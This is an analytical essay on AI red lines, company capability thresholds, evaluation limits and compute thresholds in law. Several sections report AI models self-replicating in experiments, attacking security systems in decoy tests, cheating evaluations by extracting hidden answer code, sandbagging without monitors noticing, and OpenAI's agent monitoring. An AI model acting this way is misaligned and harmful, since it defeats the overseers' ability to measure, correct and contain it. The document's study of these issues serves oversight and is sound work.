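The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of senior scientists, many of them Chinese or American. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a 2024 meeting in Beijing, proposes five red lines. The scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

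The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a nonprofit, run the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The campaign gives examples of possible red lines but does not endorse any in particular.

The table sorts both lists by their wording. Silicon UK is the source for the Beijing items on cyberattacks and deception.

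| What the item forbids | List | Kind of red line |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without human approval | Both | Capability |
| Helping people to develop weapons of mass destruction | Both | Capability |
| Carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own | Both | Capability (the Global Call forbids only "uncontrolled release") |
| Deceiving its creators about the other red lines | Beijing | Capability |
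| Acting to gain undue power and influence | Beijing | Behaviour |
| Continuing to run when people lose control and try to stop it | Global Call | Behaviour |
| Posing as a human without saying so | Global Call | Behaviour and use |
| Manipulating large populations with superhuman persuasion | Global Call | Capability and use |
| Deciding on nuclear launches, killing without human control, mass surveillance, social scoring, making child sexual abuse material | Global Call | Use |

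The Global Call divides its examples into uses and behaviours, but it explains behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which describes capability. Three of its four examples of behaviour are limits on capability. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists applications, capabilities and behaviours separately.

Whether a red line is based on capability or behaviour affects which models it would catch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test with decoy targets, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned hacking task. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Astra is much better at hacking, so a capability line would catch it first, while a behaviour line based on this test would catch only Sol. This was OpenAI's own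 simulation, and a model that doesn't attempt such attacks there may still do so elsewhere.

Behaviour lines are also very hard to satisfy if taken literally. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy blog, argues that a system must respect them even when a user tells it not to, and that developers should prove in advance that it will. It concedes that developers of today's language models probably cannot do this. In tests that try to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. Astra would still break a rule of "never" about once in twelve attempts, although OpenAI has other filters that may catch what the model lets through.

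Some red lines are easier to define than others. The OECD post compares self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with power-seeking, which is much vaguer. It suggests defining power-seeking as an action that substantially increases the system's ability to achieve goals in future. I doubt this would work, because installing a useful program might count as power-seeking. Self-replication also poses a problem, because whether a model is "able" to copy itself depends partly on whether it can reach its own weights. The same model could therefore be legal in a well-secured data centre and illegal in a poorly secured one.

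### The deadline at the end of 2026

The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines and have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. No government or UN body appears to have announced such an agreement by early December.

The campaign's timetable was more modest than its headline. Even if every step had succeeded, the year would have ended with the start of treaty talks. The campaign hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February, and that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, would define a set after consulting scientists, companies and the public. By December, the General Assembly could then pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could open them.

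After the Indian summit, the advocacy group Global Partners Digital warned that AI governance was drifting into a void. Its *Drawing the Line* (2026), published days before the Geneva meeting, asked the meeting's co-chairs to include red lines in the official outcomes and asked the UN's scientific panel to prioritise evidence on dangerous capabilities and uses. The group's examples are biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulative systems, most of which are uses rather than capabilities. Participants in the Global Call's workshops kept returning to different examples, including help with weapons, loss of control and offensive hacking. Supporters of red lines would therefore have to agree on which kind they want before governments could sign anything.

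Agreement between the United States and China would matter most for capability red lines. In 2024 their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, which limits how AI is used rather than what it can do. The campaign reports that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the need for guardrails at a 2026 summit, but no joint list of forbidden capabilities appears to have followed.

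### How a company turns a harm into a threshold

Companies have gone further than governments in writing down capability lines. Their thresholds are triggers in the sense used earlier, because a model may cross one if the company meets certain conditions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a company turns a fear into a rule, which takes five steps for its highest cybersecurity threshold, called Critical.

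1. **Harm scenario.** OpenAI considers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In this scenario, a single actor hacks military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.
2. **Ability.** OpenAI then describes what a model would have to do to make that possible. A model reaches Critical if, equipped with tools, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human intervention. (A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not know about.) It also reaches Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when somebody gives it only a broad goal.
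3. **Test.** Since nobody can let a model attack a real power grid to find out, automated tests stand in for the ability. OpenAI decides in advance what score on each test suggests that a model may have reached the threshold. Experts can follow up with slower investigations. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best software tools available.
4. **Margin.** OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound, because better tools might later bring out more ability. It also starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision.
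5. **Response.** At the lower threshold, High, a model needs adequate safeguards before release and suitable security while OpenAI develops it. At Critical, it needs safeguards against the danger even during development. The framework contained no Critical standard for safeguards and security in April 2025, so it told the company to "halt further development" until it had specified one.

The margin is the weakest step. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", meaning that tests should give warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. In October 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that existing techniques could not confidently predict one, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It had relied on rough predictions instead. A separate problem is that tests may not reliably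 show whether a model has crossed a line.

A threshold also needs a baseline, because "meaningful help" can only be judged against what people could already do. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date prevents a company from calling a model harmless because last year's model was nearly as dangerous.

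The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a different kind of threshold for automated research, which a model can reach in either of two ways. It could "fully substitute for" all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Or Anthropic could see or expect "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In the second case, automated research must also plausibly be a large part of the reason.

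Doubling here refers to the rate of growth. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, so "effective" scale grows ninefold. Twice the rate means two normal years of progress in one, so effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). In general, if a normal year multiplies effective scale by g, the threshold is g². This threshold is much more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic rewrote the definition in April because readers found the earlier wording ambiguous.

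The threshold is hard to apply. METR's November estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so a company that chose its method after seeing the results could put itself on either side of the threshold.

### What happened when Astra reached Critical

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Earlier models, including Sol, had been at the High level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would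 slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework used the word "halt".

By then OpenAI was already dealing with its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that attack, but the two events led to overlapping restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

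According to the same post, the new monitoring uses automated detectors to check a model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which look for behavior such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

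OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and formally placed Astra at Critical on 1 September. It began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. The plan it had published two days earlier limited the use of Astra for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, with a wider programme for defenders to follow.

| What the April 2025 framework required at Critical | What OpenAI did |
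|---|---|
| Halt development until the company has specified Critical-level safeguards and security standards | Paused Astra work that fell short of new controls, continued smaller-scale work, and held back the largest run until 28 August |
| Adequate safeguards during development | Isolated Astra's test environments, restricted network access and monitored its use of tools |
| Adequate safeguards before release | Trained Astra to refuse more requests, added monitors that can stop a task, and restricted advanced cyber access |

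In 2025 OpenAI also expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it was still planning that update.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what "specified" means. Before resuming development, the company had to specify what safeguards would be good enough, but it did not have to prove that they worked. On a generous reading, OpenAI did this when it listed stricter controls on 7 August, so the halt could end almost immediately. On a stricter reading, all development of Astra should have stopped until OpenAI had written a Critical standard comparable to the detailed one it already had for High. Its August and September posts describe many measures and name two dangers that safeguards must cover, malicious users and a model acting without permission, but they do not include such a standard. I think the stricter reading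 is closer to what an ordinary reader would have understood in 2025.

OpenAI seems to have been cautious in judging whether Astra had reached the line. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. The company worried that the model might have seen the answers, so it made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It worked out how to escape the browser's protections and run commands on the computer when somebody opened a file, and how to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary account.

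One browser and one operating system are hardly "many" critical systems. OpenAI may have had other evidence, but a company looking for an excuse could have used that word to keep Astra at High. OpenAI also described the threshold more loosely in its September announcement, as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to meet than "without human intervention". A critic of the 2025 framework thought the Critical cyber threshold sounded "extremely high" (*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*), but a model reached it about 16 months later.

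The threshold led to the monitoring of Astra and to limits on who could use its hacking skills, and a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold on 18 August. The threshold's role in the training pause is less clear, because OpenAI later wrote that it had paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack to strengthen its training systems. The attack might well have led to the same pause without the framework.

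### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was firmer. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. A rewritten policy dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on all developers. If one stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the careless companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).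 The company also doubted that it could state far in advance which tests and safeguards would be right.

In its new policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For automated research, for example, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a hostile state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises measures such as research into much stronger security, full logs of its internal AI development, and tests of its models' behaviour. It also publishes a safety roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments", and a risk report on its models every three to six months.

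Anthropic still makes a conditional promise to delay. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. That condition may seldom apply in an industry where the lead on Epoch's index lasts about seven weeks. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by an Anthropic insider, points out that the old policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if its competitors did not make similar ones. That is fair, but it means the original promise was weaker than many people had believed.

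### Will a company move its own line?

Critics of voluntary thresholds predict that companies will move their red lines when they reach them, because the people who enforce the lines also profit from crossing them. At OpenAI, company leaders can reject an internal safety group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a senior safety officer propose changes to its safety policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

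The timing at both companies supports the critics. OpenAI wrote "halt" when it had no model at the Critical level, and later settled for a partial pause when it might have one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds. On 10 February, two weeks before replacing its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out one of its automated-research thresholds, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

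The reply is that the people who wrote these thresholds in 2023 were guessing about models that did not exist, and they should be able to correct mistakes. Some revisions did correct mistakes. Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer because its tests could not measure one. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring from only the work it considered riskiest to all training and testing in which models as capable as Sol use tools. Revision can therefore make a policy stricter as well as looser.

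I would judge a revision by whether the reason for it concerns the danger or the burden of complying. New evidence about what models can do, or about whether a test works, is a good reason to move a line in either direction. Anthropic's main reason in February concerned the burden of complying. A competitor's behaviour does not make Anthropic's own model safer, and the company wrote that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while others carried on, had "not yet arisen".

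Anthropic may still be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but if so, the same argument applies to every voluntary red line, including OpenAI's. OpenAI already allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that relaxing would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Even with these conditions, the least careful developer affects how careful the others have to be.

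Anthropic's policy also says that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. The agency Amodei proposes would be one way to do this. Companies would lobby it to change its thresholds, and it would sometimes have good reason to, but unlike them it would have no model of its own to release.

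## Can a dangerous capability be measured well enough to enforce a limit?

An agency of the kind Amodei proposes would have to find out whether a model had crossed the threshold, mostly by testing it. A test can show that a model is able to do a dangerous task, but a model that fails might still succeed with better instructions, better tools or more time. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and how far it falls short depends on how well the testers elicit the model's abilities.

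A model's test score depends on the elicitation method. The model's capability is the highest score it could reach with any method that someone could realistically use. Testers try a few methods and report the best result, which may be far below that maximum. A capability limit has to concern the maximum, because a criminal who wants the model to work will keep trying new methods.

Tests can also miss a capability by chance. For its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute normally gave each model ten attempts at a task. A model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of about 26%, since a model with that rate fails ten times in a row about one time in twenty. Even with a 5% success rate, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

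### One model, many scores

Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different harnesses. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model selects to carry forward. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

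| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

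ARC-AGI-3 does not test a dangerous capability, but scores on a hacking test could vary in the same way. If a law banned every model that scored above 90%, Astra would be legal with the standard harness and illegal with the other, whatever setting it ran at. Requiring a minimum testing budget would not fix this, because the higher scores also cost less to produce.

Comparisons between models can also mislead when the scores come from different harnesses. A widely quoted comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Sol's figure came from the standard harness. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%.

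A regulator could count the highest score a model gets with any harness, which seems right, since customers will use whatever works best. But it would often need the developer's help to find that harness. OpenAI volunteered this information in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but OpenAI's Sol solved all six with the company's own harness. OpenAI was advertising its model, but if a high score meant a ban, it would have had a strong reason to keep quiet about the settings.

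Testers also have to decide what counts as success. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length, in hours of skilled human work, of the tasks a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

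| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. If the law set a limit of 40 hours, Sol would be under it by the usual method and over it by the other two. The right way to count cheating depends on what the limit is for. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do a long engineering task, but it has shown some skill at getting around barriers, so a rule about hacking should not treat the theft as a plain failure. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so two careful laboratories could get different rates.

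A capability limit needs a lot of detail if two officials are to apply it in the same way. It might forbid the release of any model that completes more than half of a named set of tasks. It would also have to specify the test conditions, for example that testers use a version trained not to refuse, choose the best harness available, spend up to $50,000 on each run and allow ten attempts at each task. It would need a rule for scoring cheating too. Changing any one of these terms could change whether a particular model may be released.

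### Tests wear out

Models may soon score near the maximum on even a well-specified test. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and by September Astra had nearly completed it, at least with one harness. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Astra scored 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench, where Sol had scored 78.5%.

Once a model reaches the maximum score on a test, the result can still show that it has passed a threshold, but not by how much, and it cannot distinguish the model from a stronger successor. Harder tests can distinguish them for a while. The software developer Simon Willison notes that on ExploitGym, another hacking test, Sol scored 30.3% and Astra 42.4%. A law that named ExploitBench would already need amending. Letting officials substitute a harder test would make the law last longer, but developers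 would know less about where the threshold will be when they finish training.

### Has AI crossed the self-replication line?

Both of the best-known lists of red lines include AI that copies itself without human approval. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two systems had crossed this line. They gave each system ten attempts at the instruction "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". An attempt succeeded if the system, without help, started a separate working copy with the same functions. The system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded five times, and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded nine times. Both models have published weights and were weaker than the leading models of the time.

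OpenAI and Google had reported that their own, stronger models could do little of what self-replication requires. Pan and colleagues used a slightly better harness, which made the model plan three steps ahead, and suspected that the companies had not drawn out their models' full abilities. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work on a larger scale. Each system now had to log in to a second simulated machine and set itself up there, and 11 of 32 did so at least once in ten attempts.

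The UK AI Security Institute split self-replication into component skills, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require, buying computing power and keeping access to a machine. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute still judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing.

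These findings are compatible because the two groups measured different things. Pan and colleagues tested the whole process but made most of it easy. In 2024 the system started in a folder that held its own code and weights, and it put the copy on the same device. In 2025 the researchers supplied the login details, and the second machine was similar to the first. The institute's tasks covered more of the obstacles an escaping system would meet, such as paying for a server, but no model had to complete them all in one run. These differences also help explain why the institute's models did worst at setting up a copy and keeping it running, the later stages that Pan's best systems managed in most attempts.

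The groups also defined the capability differently. The institute defines self-replication as a model copying itself "without being explicitly prompted to do so", whereas Pan and colleagues told their systems to do it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in February 2026, requires a copy "onto other machines or clusters", so the ten repeated trials on one device in 2024 would not count. Under the red-line lists' wording, a developer could argue that the researchers' instruction was human approval. Whether AI had crossed the line by 2024 therefore depends on which definition the law uses.

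In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the validity of both lines of research. They judged the Fudan study to be weak evidence for the capability and the institute's component tests to be weak evidence against it, so they rated the overall case "speculative". They covered only models available up to mid-2025.

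Newer results are closer to Pan's view. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break into another computer and set up a working copy of an AI system there in a single run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. The target computers were deliberately vulnerable and undefended, and real networks often have stronger protection, as Euronews (2026) reported. The Claude models also copied another model's weights, because they had no access to their own. The test falls short of an AI escaping into the world, but it combines steps that earlier researchers had tested separately. Three months before the paper, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had described combining the relevant abilities robustly, over long periods and in real environments,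 as "beyond current systems".

Air and colleagues left out runs in which the model refused. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of the 36 runs where it cooperated (33%), or 15% of all 82 runs. Leaving out refusals makes sense for a capability limit, because somebody may remove the safeguards that cause them. A rule about a product as sold might reasonably include refusals.

A law against self-replication should probably specify which obstacles a system must overcome and who supplies the resources. But according to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has dropped self-replication from its capability thresholds, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases.

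### Models that notice the test

Everything so far assumes that a model does its best when tested, but a model could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, and researchers have shown that models told to sandbag can do so without the monitors noticing. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed this even for open-weight models several generations behind the frontier.

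There is little evidence that models deliberately underperform on tests unprompted. The institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no case in which a model reasoned openly about underperforming, though a few models noticed the test and acted differently. The search could find only what the models wrote down. Uuk and colleagues rated six studies of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Three found evidence that models have it and three found evidence against. The strongest study was among those against, so they called the property "weakly implausible" for models up to mid-2025.

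In June 2026, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but did not publish how often these occurred. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If later models seemed much better behaved, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

A regulator may therefore be unable to tell whether a low score means that a model lacks the capability or that it deliberately underperformed. The tests would also be least reliable for the most capable models, where errors matter most, because those models are presumably better at recognising a test. The institute found sandbagging harder to detect when researchers had trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when they had told it to underperform. A company facing a ban could train its model in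 the same way and present the low score as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

### Capability that arrives after the test

A model's abilities can grow after testing, even if the model tried its best and testers used the best tools available, because people build better tools. The UK AI Security Institute used a standard programming test to compare the strongest models with minimal tools against the strongest agents that outsiders had built. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the tools raised the average success rate by almost 40%. A new model with minimal tools typically did not match the best agent from the previous generation. The gap has since narrowed, but the institute cannot say whether this is because tools now matter less or because models are close to the test's ceiling.

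More computing power at the time of use can also raise a model's score. Astra's score with the standard harness rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. Further training can help too, and the institute found that small open models trained specifically for persuasion could rival larger, more expensive ones. Models also make their own tools. When testers let Astra run code, it wrote a set of programs for each game, including a maze solver.

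The institute admits that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do, especially when someone sets out to misuse them. It often cannot retrain the models it tests, doesn't use the most computing power possible and doesn't always build special tools. If a government body working with the developers has these limits, then a certificate that a model is safe covers only one model with one set of tools on one date. A regulator could require a developer to retest a model whenever it changed the tools, but nobody could enforce that on people who had downloaded the weights.

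Testing also happens late. By the time there is a model to test, the company's staff may already be using it, as OpenAI's were when it decided that Astra might be at the Critical level. The delay is worse when the weights are published, because anyone can download the model in the meantime. Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that some models could have replicated themselves as early as June 2024, about six months before the first paper reporting self-replication. A limit based on training compute would avoid this delay.

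### What a regulator could do about it

A regulator could set the legal limit below the level it fears, to allow for weak elicitation, but it is hard to decide how far below. METR's highest and lowest figures for Sol differ by a factor of about 24. If the government feared a model that could do a month's work alone, about 170 hours, a margin that large would put the limit at about seven hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol's lowest figure of 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The limit would therefore also have prohibited Opus 4.6, which came out in February. A smaller margin would be less disruptive, but nobody knows how much protection it would give.

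Repeating the tests helps with chance and with new tools. It doesn't help much with a model that underperforms on purpose. Let u be the probability that a dangerous model underperforms throughout, and m the probability that a single test misses the danger when the model does try. If the tests are independent, the probability that the model passes k of them is

u + (1 − u) × m^k.

If u is 5% and m is 20%, the model passes one test 24% of the time and three tests 6% of the time. Repeating the test more often can't bring the figure below 5%. Only a different kind of evidence could, such as the model's internal activity. But the institute found that its detectors based on internal activity became less accurate on a larger model doing more complicated work.

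Forecasting could deal with the timing problem. Pan and colleagues found that systems replicated themselves only when their model's average score on LiveBench, a general benchmark, exceeded 39. A regulator could use such a score as an early warning and test smaller versions of a model before the developer trained the full one. But the correlation between general score and success was 0.69, so the score accounts for only about half of the variation in success. METR has used a related method. It judged that further small improvements to GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous, then checked this on a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That model had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and METR considered it an incremental, low-risk improvement.

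Forecasting from earlier models works as long as progress is smooth. In tests by Air and colleagues, GPT-5 succeeded in none of 47 runs and GPT-5.1 in none of 85. Four months after GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of its runs. A forecast from the first two models would have put GPT-5.4's success rate near zero.

The remaining option is to put the burden of proof on the developer, so that doubt counts against release. This would matter more for Sol than any improvement to the tests. Because no estimate for Sol was robust, a regulator could not prove that it exceeded a 40-hour limit, and OpenAI could not prove that it was under the limit unless the regulator accepted other evidence. METR did accept other evidence, using the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

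It might be impossible for a developer to prove that its model lacks a dangerous capability. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically without acting irresponsibly, since a realistic test of escape risks an actual escape. If so, a law that demanded proof would ban every highly capable model, and legislators would have to say what lesser evidence is enough. They could let a developer concede that its model may have the capability and show that the safeguards would contain it. The dispute would then be about whether the safeguards work, and the UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it has tested.

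The evidence would also have to come from evaluators whose conclusions the developer cannot block. METR's agreement with OpenAI gave the company the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

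## Compute thresholds that trigger legal duties, and how they are outrun

A compute threshold avoids many of the difficulties of testing, because a developer has to decide before a training run starts how much computing it will use. The main thresholds in current laws, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, trigger duties but do not forbid larger runs.

### How to count training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the hardware:

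C = N × H × U × L

The total number of operations in a training run is the number of chips, times the most operations each chip can do in a second, times the average share of that maximum in use, times the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each do about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. At 35% use, they do 3.5 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 after 2.9 million seconds, or about 33 days. The same chips would reach 10^23 in eight hours and 10^26 in eleven months.

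The other method estimates training compute from the size of the model and its training data. For a large language model that uses all its weights on every token (a word or piece of a word), the total is about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22. A model with 100 billion weights would pass 10^25 after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

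Neither method is exact. If the developer in the first example expected 35% use and got 45%, its 33-day run would reach 1.3 × 10^25. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 for a model that was just over 10^25. Models range over several powers of ten, so few are close enough to a threshold for these errors to matter.

### The case for a crude first filter

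*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, argues that compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a regulator's attention. A developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it in advance, and a cloud company renting out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data. The measure is also hard to game. With a given algorithm, using less compute produces a less capable model, whereas a developer can deliberately lower a benchmark score without making the model much worse.

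Training with more compute also costs more. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assumed a low rental price and left out the cost of staff and earlier experiments. Thresholds at these levels would therefore have exempted most universities and start-ups.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that regulators would need to watch only five to ten of the world's biggest companies, each capable of one or two frontier runs a year. He thought a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, might be possible by 2030 and would use as much electricity as a city of a million people. He added that his argument would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training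 over many sites.

Because compute is a crude proxy for danger, Heim and Koessler conclude that it should trigger only light duties that a regulator can later lift, such as notification and testing, and that more burdensome safeguards should depend on the test results. Regulators in other fields use thresholds similarly. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks the concentration of a contaminant before it orders a full ecological assessment, and the EU requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

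### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption that the provider can contest | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Notify the government, report security measures and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
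| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish information about each new model, report critical safety incidents; above $500 million in yearly revenue, also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, with further conditions on how advanced and risky the system is | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

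Of these, the EU threshold covers the most models. By July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, developers and researchers had reported or estimated that a handful of models were above 10^25, and no developer had officially reported one above 10^26. Only one model was estimated to be above the US threshold for biological data. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 passed 10^26 in 2025. The forecast discussed earlier has a median of 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26 by the end of 2026.

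In 2026 the EU postponed many of its rules for high-risk AI systems but kept the original timetable for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

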